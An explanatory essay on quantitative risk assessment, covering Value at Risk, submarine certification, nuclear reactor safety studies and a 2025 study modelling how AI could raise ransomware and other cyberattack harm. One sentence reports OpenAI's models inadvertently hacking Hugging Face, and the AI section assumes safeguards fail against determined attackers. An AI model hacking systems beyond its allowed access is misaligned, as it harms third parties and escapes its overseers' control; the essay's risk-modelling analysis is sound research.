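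Defenders of VaR blamed the people who used it. American Banker's *Viewpoint* argued that no major bank, regulator or legislator had foreseen house prices falling by 20% to 70%, so the models were not at fault. Bookstaber accepted most of the criticisms of VaR but said it was "not central to this crisis". Managers did not need a model to see their stocks of hard-to-sell securities grow from a few billion dollars to $30 billion or $40 billion. Some of the worst losses came from CDOs for which regulators had based capital requirements on credit ratings, not VaR.

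Bookstaber's evidence makes it hard to argue that banks would have avoided the crisis without VaR. The ratings that replaced it for those CDOs did very badly, and the managers' unaided judgement did no better. The argument that VaR did harm depends on whether it made managers and regulators more confident than they would otherwise have been. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened in 2008 without VaR. Bookstaber recommended adding stress tests for crises and using cruder measures that depend less on the past, such as the ratio of a bank's own capital to its total assets.

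### False precision, anchoring and omissions

An exact-looking figure can make people forget how uncertain it is. The simulation of the invented firm's ransomware risk gave an average yearly loss of $161,000, but given the analysts' own range for the chance of an attack, that average could be anywhere from $81,000 to $242,000. A manager who saw only the $161,000 might approve a $150,000 safeguard that stopped every attack, without realising that the analysis barely supported the decision.

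*Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, by Pasman and Rogers, reports that the gaps between teams assessing industrial hazards can be much larger, reaching orders of magnitude, and that analysts seldom present ranges. It also describes a review of 12 techniques for calculating how much to trust a safety argument. For each technique, the reviewers found a case where it gave an implausible answer.

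JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations* adds that accidents rated as very unlikely seem to happen regularly. The ratings could still be right, because 10,000 sites that each have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion would average one explosion a year. A better test would compare the number of explosions across all sites with the total the assessments predicted.

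Published figures can also pull later estimates towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Birte Englich and colleagues later found a similar effect in German legal professionals, who proposed longer sentences for a shoplifter after rolling a high number with loaded dice. A published loss figure is more relevant than a dice roll, so analysts should give it some weight, but they may stay too close to it when their own firm is very different. They can reduce the effect by writing down an estimate before looking at anyone else's, though neither experiment tested cyber risk analysts.

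People also tend to overlook what a model leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version without several major causes, such as ignition faults. They should have moved the probability of those causes into "all other problems", raising it to nearly half of the total, but they gave it only about 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. The experiment suggests that Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is a useful reminder, but that people will probably assign it too little probability. A plain list of known omissions would help more, since people in the experiment gave the missing causes far more weight when the diagram showed them.

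### Numbers chosen to fit the decision

A model can't improve a decision that somebody has already made, but it can make that decision harder to challenge. The $50,000 control breaks even at a 10% chance of the loss, so a manager who wants it can write down 11%, and one who doesn't can write down 9%. Nobody could prove either estimate wrong from the firm's records.

The same thing can happen with ratings. Krisper describes a car safety standard under which engineers rate each hazard partly by drivers' exposure to it, measured either by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts. Reversing happens on almost every drive but takes up very little driving time, so an engineer could justify either a high rating or a much lower one. In a borderline case, a small change can move the hazard down a safety class, and Krisper estimates that moving from the strictest class to the second strictest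 halves the development work. An engineer on a tight budget therefore has a strong reason to prefer the lower rating. Risk management writer Julian Talbot (2018) warns that people with an agenda can get misleading ratings out of a matrix.

The usual remedy is an independent reviewer. Oberkampf (2011), in *Weaknesses and Failures of Risk Assessment*, reviewed several disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers had overruled data on leaking seals before that accident. He argued that when a risk assessment gets no independent review, it is because the people in charge chose not to have one. He also noted that decision-makers tend to dislike wider ranges of uncertainty. That gives analysts a reason to report narrow ones, even if nobody asks them to change the answer.

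### Certifying submarines without probabilities

The US Navy does not use probability estimates to certify its submarines. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's account to Congress. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, workers had tested 145 of them and found 14% substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes at least one failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor then shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

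Somebody could have made that rough estimate of 400 bad joints before the submarine sailed, and it would have been a good reason to keep the submarine in port. Less than two months after the submarine sank, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme, which requires proof that every critical part meets its standard. The programme is deliberately narrow, covering only whether the hull keeps water out and whether the submarine can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

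The Navy's submarine certification depends on "objective quality evidence". Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines this as any statement of fact about quality, in numbers or words, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Probabilistic risk assessments usually can't be verified, so the Navy doesn't use them for certification. For a welded joint, acceptable evidence might include records of the material, the welder's qualification, the test results and the signature of the person who did the work. If the records are missing, the Navy won't certify the joint, however good the welder was. Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to produce new records before the submarine can dive without restrictions again.

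The Navy also divides authority so that schedule pressure can't easily override the rules. Managers responsible for cost and delivery can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety office checks that both groups follow the requirements. Audit teams of 20 to 30 people come mostly from other SUBSAFE sites. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

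Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. When Leveson's book appeared in 2011, the Navy had lost no certified submarine in nearly 50 years. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified, and Sullivan says the programme would not have prevented the likely cause. Luck is a poor explanation for this record, because the Navy lost three submarines between the end of the Second World War and 1963, and even at that slower rate it would have lost about eight more by 2011. But designs and training improved too, so we can't credit SUBSAFE with the whole improvement. We also can't tell from the record whether leaving out probabilities helped. More direct evidence for SUBSAFE came in 2005, when the San Francisco hit an underwater mountain. One person died, but the submarine did not flood and returned to port under its own power.

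This approach suits submarines because the Navy knows which danger it is guarding against and understands the physics. It can inspect the parts, control who works on them and delay a voyage until the evidence is complete. It also has too few submarines to check an estimate of how often a very rare failure happens, so if a manager under pressure argued that a doubtful joint had only a small chance of failing, nobody could prove otherwise. But the manager couldn't deny that a test record was missing.

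Inspection can also get worse over time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals. The Navy does sometimes use probabilities. Touzet and colleagues report that analysts estimate them when a technology is too new to have a record, as with the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries.

A company can't certify its whole network this way, because attackers adapt and much of the software belongs to other firms. It can still demand such evidence for a few essential safeguards, for example by testing every month that it can restore its files from backup. That would show whether the backups work, but the company would still need an estimate to decide how much to spend on them.

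### Tests for a rough model

A rough model is more likely to help than to harm if it passes these tests:

1. The model is probably accurate enough to beat whatever people would do without it, after counting its cost.
2. The decision stays the same when the analyst varies the uncertain inputs across their plausible ranges. If it changes, the people deciding know that the model hasn't settled the question.
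3. The analyst has asked which way the errors probably lean, and whether that is the more expensive way to be wrong.
4. A list of what the model leaves out appears beside the result.
5. Nobody can improve the figure without also reducing the risk.
6. The analyst wrote down the estimate before anyone made the decision, and an independent person has tried to reproduce it.
7. No affordable test or inspection would answer the question directly.

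## What did nuclear safety gain from a flawed first estimate?

The first full estimate of the chance of a reactor meltdown would have failed several of these tests. Reviewers could hardly follow its calculations, it dismissed some dangers too easily, and its summary made the results look far more certain than they were. Yet nuclear regulators still use its methods, and people who want quantitative models of AI risk cite it more than any other precedent.

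### Why regulators turned to probabilities

A reactor's fuel, or core, keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if it loses its cooling water. Early American regulators relied on a sealed containment building to hold in the radioactivity if that happened. In a 1957 study, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people if emergency cooling and containment both failed. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

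In 1966, experts reviewing plans for two large reactors realised that a molten core might breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue instead that one was extremely unlikely. To make that argument, it needed to estimate the probability.

Earlier estimates of reactor risk had differed widely. In the mid-1960s, one estimate for the AEC put major accidents at no more than one in 500 reactor-years, while another put them between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric later claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put that chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

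The AEC also had a publicity problem, because opponents of nuclear power kept quoting the 1957 death toll. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate probabilities as well as consequences. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

### How the study calculated the chance of a meltdown

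The NRC, which had by then replaced the AEC as regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, one of each main American type, by combining two kinds of diagram, a method engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. In the study's simplified example, a plant's safety systems need both alternating current, which drives the pumps, and direct current, which runs the controls. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance that the safety systems lose power is about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail. If the grid has a 0.02 chance of failing, the generators have a 0.05 chance, and the two are independent, the chance of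 losing both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Analysts continue down the tree until they reach parts that fail often enough to have records, which lets them estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it never has.

An event tree starts with a mishap and works forwards to its possible outcomes. For example, a large cooling pipe might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking each year, and the emergency cooling might fail 1% of the time when it has power. Both figures are invented.

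| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Yearly chance | Does the core melt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling both work | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | About 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | About 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| Power fails, so cooling fails too | 0.0001 × 0.002 | 1 in 5 million | Yes |

Adding the last two rows gives about a 1 in 800,000 chance per year of a meltdown from this cause. The real study traced thousands of such sequences.

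The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the grid and the generators fail independently. If one cause, such as an earthquake, disables both in 1 of every 100 accidents, the chance of losing power rises from 0.002 to about 0.012, and the total chance of a meltdown nearly doubles. This is the reactor version of accumulation risk. Rasmussen's team called the search for shared causes the most uncertain part of its work. It also left sabotage out of its totals because it found no convincing way to estimate how likely an attempt was.

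The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It thought most core melts would kill nobody. It put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year across all 100 reactors, which the summary compared with the chance of a meteorite hitting a populated area.

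The team argued that errors of a factor of ten or more often don't matter for probabilities this small. That is reasonable when the other risks in the comparison are 10,000 times larger, but it is a weak argument if a regulator wants to know whether a plant's risk is above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Rasmussen had won the AEC's approval in 1973 with a rough guess of one in a million for a meltdown that seriously harmed people's health. The 1974 draft put the overall chance of an accident at 1 in 17,000, which surprised even the people who had paid for the study. According to Wellock, this high estimate ended regulators' faith in the one-in-a-million figure. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

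### What the reviewers rejected and kept

In response to strong criticism of the study, the NRC appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the study's margins of error were certainly too narrow, though the group could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. The margins allowed for probabilities five times higher or lower, which was not enough because the study had too little data, treated shared causes of failure inadequately and used some incorrect statistical methods.

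The reviewers also doubted the conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Other errors made the study overstate the risk. For example, it did not account for operators improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done.

Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most harshly, calling it a poor description of the report. The summary had grown out of a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks, which an AEC commissioner had added partly for public relations.

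Lewis and colleagues nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had already used it to trace the largest source of meltdown risk in one reactor type to a problem with check valves, which operators of the affected reactors had then dealt with. They also complained that the NRC had not given small leaks and human error enough priority in its research and regulation. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

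In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. But it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's probabilities to compare accident sequences or designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. The NRC thus trusted the study's rankings more than its absolute estimates, which is consistent with the evidence on other crude models. But even a ranking is unreliable if the analysts have wrongly dismissed fires.

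### Three Mile Island as a test

On 28 March 1979, two months after that statement, pumps supplying cooling water failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from helping. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so operators believed the valve was shut. They turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident.

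According to an NRC history of risk assessment, the study partly foresaw this. It correctly found that a small leak could lead to a meltdown and that the containment would probably limit the harm, but it did not describe operators turning off pumps because they misread their instruments. It also examined a different manufacturer's reactor, so the sequences aren't directly comparable.

"Small leaks and human error" is a broad category, so an accident that fits it supports the study only modestly. Such an accident is stronger evidence for preferring the study to the earlier view, which had focused on large pipe breaks.

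*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* reports that the accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the US, and concludes that this is consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that size. The accident fits the study's estimate for a core melt less well. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years was only 2%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 10%, and at the old figure of one in a million, it was 0.04%. The accident therefore suggests that the study's estimate was too low, but it was still about 50 times more likely under that estimate than under the figure it replaced.

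### What the NRC did next

Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled that the January statement had a "chilling effect on the staff", according to another NRC account. The accident at Three Mile Island revived the method, and researchers began filling the gaps that Lewis's group had identified, including earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on losing both grid power and backup generators, a danger that the study had flagged 13 years earlier.

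The same year, the NRC asked the operator of every American plant to search for that plant's own weaknesses, and most operators used a PRA. Two plants with similar reactors can have different pumps, wiring and flood risks, so an industry-wide average is little help in deciding what to fix. The NRC also re-examined five plants in *Severe Accident Risks*. Having learned from the first study, it appointed a special committee to review the work.

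In 1986 the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. That is hard to check directly, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. Meeting these goals doesn't prove that a plant is safe, and the plant must still follow fixed engineering rules. For example, important safety systems must work even if any single component fails, however unlikely the operator thinks that failure is.

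The NRC's staff used the method unevenly at first, according to the report of a working group set up in 1991 to address the problem (NRC 1994). A 1995 policy statement encouraged wider use, but only to support the existing rules and "defense in depth", the practice of having several independent layers of protection.

### Apostolakis's defence

In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who advised the NRC, makes the best-known case for using the numbers this way. He argues that decisions should be "risk-informed", not "risk-based". A risk-based regulator might approve any plant with an estimated risk below 1 in 10,000. A risk-informed regulator uses the estimate to find weak points and question old rules, but also looks at test results, safety margins and layers of defence.

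His examples show what quantifying risk can add to a list of dangers. Engineers had identified 313 ways in which the space shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail, and put 106 of them on a critical list. A quantitative assessment attributed 99% of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle to just 20, two of which weren't on the critical list. At an incinerator for chemical weapons, analysts found during construction that vapour could build up and ignite in a furnace airlock, so the builders added a vent.

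Critics often cite the space shuttle against Apostolakis, because old studies had put the chance of losing one as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, and NASA lost two in 113. He replies that an early quantitative assessment gave a range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. That range implies 0.5 to 1.5 expected losses in 113 flights, so two losses were unlucky but not surprising. This is a good reply, though it also shows how much the conclusion depends on which assessment people believe. He adds that NASA made little use of the numbers.

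He rejects the objection that the results are too uncertain to be useful, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does an assessment. He insists that independent experts must review every assessment before anyone uses it. He also says the method is bad at handling software faults, poor safety culture, design errors, and operators who make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island.

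The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, which Apostolakis cites as an example of the criticism, objects that the NRC was using flawed assessments to cut safety margins. It says the assessments assumed that plants obeyed every safety requirement, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assumed that plants had no design faults and that ageing did no damage. Apostolakis points to an NRC study which found that only 1% of the design violations reported in 1998 had any safety significance. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since 1% of several hundred design problems a year still means a few safety-significant ones.

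The objection is most serious when operators use an assessment to relax a rule. Overestimating a risk may lead them to waste money on an unnecessary vent, but people may die if they underestimate it and remove a safeguard the plant needs. Since 1998, NRC guidance has let operators use PRA to support changes to their requirements, but they must also show that the plant keeps its layers of defence and adequate safety margins.

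Apostolakis says that no formal method exists for combining numerical estimates with the traditional rules, so the decision rests on judgement. Relying on judgement protects the public from a bad estimate, but it also makes it hard to tell how much a good one contributed to the decision.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The table compares the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 with the record. The reactor-years in the last two rows are approximate.

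| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents with core melting | Expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, up to Three Mile Island | 400 | 1 | 0.02 |
| US, since then | 4,500 | 0 | 0.2 |
| World, up to and including Fukushima | 14,500 | 3 | 0.7 |

The three accidents in the last row are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, four times the study's rate. If the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%. But the study covered only American reactors of the 1970s, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents raises the observed rate to one per 2,900 reactor-years. Including small and experimental reactors would raise it further.

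Fukushima shows how a PRA can identify the right accident sequence and still get its probability wrong. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. Rasmussen's team had considered the loss of both power sources an important danger. But an analyst who multiplied the two failure rates, as in the fault tree above, would have badly underestimated the chance of losing both at a site where one wave could reach all the generators.

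*Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites research that found probabilistic risk assessments "dramatically" underestimate the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, had taken the opposite view of the 1975 study. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's estimates were at most four times too low and more likely too high. The worldwide accident rate has been about four times the study's estimate, which is right at that limit.

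The American record since 1979 is encouraging, but it can't confirm that plants meet the NRC's benchmark. If the true rate is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in 4,500 reactor-years is 64%. If the true rate is five times higher, the chance is still 11%. Estimates for newer designs are even harder to check. The manufacturer Areva claimed a rate of one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. If that were true and 400 of them were running, the first accident would take about 4,000 years on average.

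### How much credit do the numbers deserve?

The calculations changed people's minds. The AEC wanted reassurance, and its own expert expected to provide it, but the study found that meltdowns were much more likely than they had thought. A team that only listed possible accidents could have found the faulty valves, but would have had more trouble showing that small leaks deserved more attention than large ones.

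Some people had recognized part of this without such a study. In the 1960s General Electric argued, correctly, that regulators were overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The company produced its very poor estimate of one in 400 trillion at about the same time.

The study's findings did not lead to enough action on their own. The NRC had the warning about small leaks for more than three years before Three Mile Island, and Lewis's group told the agency six months before the accident that it was paying too little attention. After the accident, the industry also improved its training, control rooms and sharing of information about faults, so nobody can say how much of the later safety record is due to PRA. The Navy's submarine programme achieved a similarly good record without using probabilities for certification.

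The nuclear precedent is also selective. Advocates seldom mention other flawed early estimates, such as the AEC's useless ones from the 1960s or the 1-in-100,000 estimate for the shuttle. Many of the favourable accounts of PRA come from people who worked for the NRC or advised it, who know the subject well but are describing a method their own institution adopted. Wellock, the NRC's historian, himself warns that PRA's eventual success has given its histories a "narrative of inevitability".

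Luck also affected how people remember the 1975 study. The next serious accident began with a small leak and involved human error, two dangers the study had emphasised. If the fire at Browns Ferry had melted a core instead, critics would probably now cite the study as a warning against trusting such estimates.

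## How have cyber risk methods been applied to AI?

In December 2025 the AI safety organisation SaferAI and co-authors published nine models of how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). They present the models as a first attempt and hope risk assessment for AI will move from verbal to numerical, as it did for nuclear power.

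AI companies mostly judge danger by testing what a system can do. If it reaches a set level of ability, the company adds safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that such tests don't show how much harm to expect, or how far the safeguards reduce it. Their models estimate the harm in dollars:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This method is close to FAIR, but it covers losses to all victims of one kind of attack worldwide instead of losses to one firm. The team first estimates each factor for attackers without AI, then for attackers with it. The increase is the "uplift" from AI.

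### Choosing nine attacks

Each model describes one type of attacker, target and method. The team ranked attackers from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the top operations of the most capable states), using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), counts 560 possible combinations of these. The team dropped those that were unrealistic, near-duplicates or unlikely to benefit from AI, favoured attacks that were already common, and consulted four security experts.

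| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, an amateur | Small or medium-sized firm | Fraudulent emails, then a altered invoice |
| Level 2, one to three criminals | Organisation with valuable data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| Level 2 | Small or medium-sized firm | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals |
| Level 3, a gang of about ten | Bank, retailer or telecoms firm | Flooding its systems with traffic |
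| Level 3 | Small company | Ransomware |
| Level 3 | Large company | Ransomware |
| Level 4, a leading state-level team | Regional electricity company | Causing power cuts |
| Level 4 | Electricity company serving several states | Causing power cuts |
| Level 5, a top state unit | Weapons manufacturer | Spying with malware that rewrites itself |

Choosing familiar attacks gave the team more records to work from but left out new kinds of attacker, which the team expected to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. During that period, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, an incident that fits none of the nine risk models. But one case doesn't show that such attacks are a large part of the total risk.

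### Ransomware against a small company, before AI

In the published example, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million rents ransomware from a larger criminal operator and attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gang breaks in through a known flaw that the company hasn't fixed, copies files, locks the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private.

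Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so the team estimated one. It assumed that eight ransomware operators have about 700 customers between them, and that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock files, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range of one to 40 under lower and higher assumptions.

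The team estimated the gang's attempts per year in three ways. The gang's working hours would allow about 150, reported successes implied about 350, and the income needed to keep members motivated implied 400. The team chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. It got the figure of 350 by assuming that one attempt in ten succeeds. With the 6.4% success rate it calculated later, that figure would have been about 550.

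To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' activity into 14 "tactics", and kept the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. It assumed that the attackers' preparations were certain to succeed. For each range in the table, there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

| Stage | What the gang has to do | Most likely chance of success (range) |
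|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break in through the flaw | 60% (25–90%) |
| Execution | Run its own code | 50% (20–90%) |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% (25–90%) |
| Discovery | Find important files and backups | 85% (70–95%) |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% (50–80%) |
| Collection | Gather files worth stealing | 90% (75–95%) |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its malware | 90% (80–100%) |
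| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% (70–90%) |
| Impact | Lock the files | 80% (60–90%) |

Each figure assumes that the gang has got through the earlier stages, so multiplying all nine gives the chance that the whole attack works, 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. The team also assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The total is therefore:

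10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × about $800,000 = about $102 million a year

The team checked this against known ransom payments. By its estimates, each gang collects $2.1 million a year. If the roughly 3,000 people in the business all earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The match is encouraging for the estimates of attempts, success and ransoms. But the number of gangs cancels out of the calculation, so the check does not test the estimate of ten gangs, which is one of the least certain inputs.

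### From test scores to attacks

To estimate uplift, the team needed a measure of AI ability that it could link to each factor. It reviewed more than 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench tests whether an AI can find, exploit or repair real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

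The team linked BountyBench to the number of gangs, the number of attempts, and the stages of breaking in, running code and gaining administrator privileges. It linked Cybench to spreading through the network, encrypting files, and the size and likelihood of ransom payments. Some of these links are weak. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, for example, and the team used Cybench for it because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the gang could encrypt the files.

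The team also simplified the scores by treating each AI system as able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. The best system on BountyBench had found five flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The team therefore treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding the 15th would exceed 113. The system had actually found only two of those 14, along with three much harder flaws.

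At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best system on BountyBench found 12.5% of the flaws. The team used these scores for its "state of the art" case. It also modelled a "saturated" case, in which AI reliably solves even the hardest tasks in the set. The saturated case was hypothetical in late 2025, but AI systems such as OpenAI's Astra have since become much better at hacking. The state-of-the-art case is therefore out of date, and the saturated case is probably a better guide to what attackers could do with the strongest current systems.

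Both cases assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because safeguards have often failed to stop determined users. They also assume that companies' defences stay the same.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

There are no records of how a gang's chance of breaking in changes with an AI system's benchmark score, so the team used expert elicitation, a structured way to get estimates from specialists. It approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked only on the model of ransomware against small companies. For a typical question, they had to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, then estimate a gang's chance of completing one stage of an attack with that system's help.

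For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert answered 50 questions, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. The team left out stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success, since AI could add little there. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They then answered all the questions again.

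The discussion revealed disagreements that a final average would have hidden. Some experts expected AI to bring in many new gangs, since it can supply technical skill. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because ransomware operators choose whom to work with, and one operator, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

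Some of the experts' answers didn't make sense. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty. The experts agreed more about probabilities than about the number of gangs or the damage, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

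Murray and colleagues checked their figures for attackers without AI separately, by sending them to outside reviewers. In one test, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was reading critically, but the test covered only one person and can't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

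Studying this one model cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare their estimates with those of the human experts. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

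### The ransomware result with AI

Murray and colleagues published detailed figures for the simulated experts. The table compares the simulated experts' most likely values and ranges with the original estimates for attackers without AI.

| Factor | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
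| Initial access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Execution | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Privilege escalation | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Lateral movement | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Impact | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5 million) |

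No single factor changes much, but the small increases multiply. With the most likely values, the same simple calculation as before shows estimated yearly harm rising from $102 million to about $260 million with late-2025 AI, and to about $590 million with saturated benchmarks.

The team's own totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws. In each draw, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. Using one expert per draw matters because an expert who expects AI to help with one stage may well expect it to help with others, and mixing experts would make these differences between them cancel out.

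With late-2025 AI, the most likely result was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With saturated benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million for attackers without AI, because when a simulation multiplies many uncertain factors, its most common result can be well below the product of their most likely values.

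The ranges cover uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not the variation from one year to the next.

Human experts expected far more uplift than the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, as errors in FAIR's factors do, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

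A minority of very high values pulled the average of the human-based results above the 75th percentile. The human experts' ranges also developed heavier tails as the assumed AI became more capable. The simulated experts' ranges did not, although uncertainty should grow when people estimate the effects of systems that don't exist yet.

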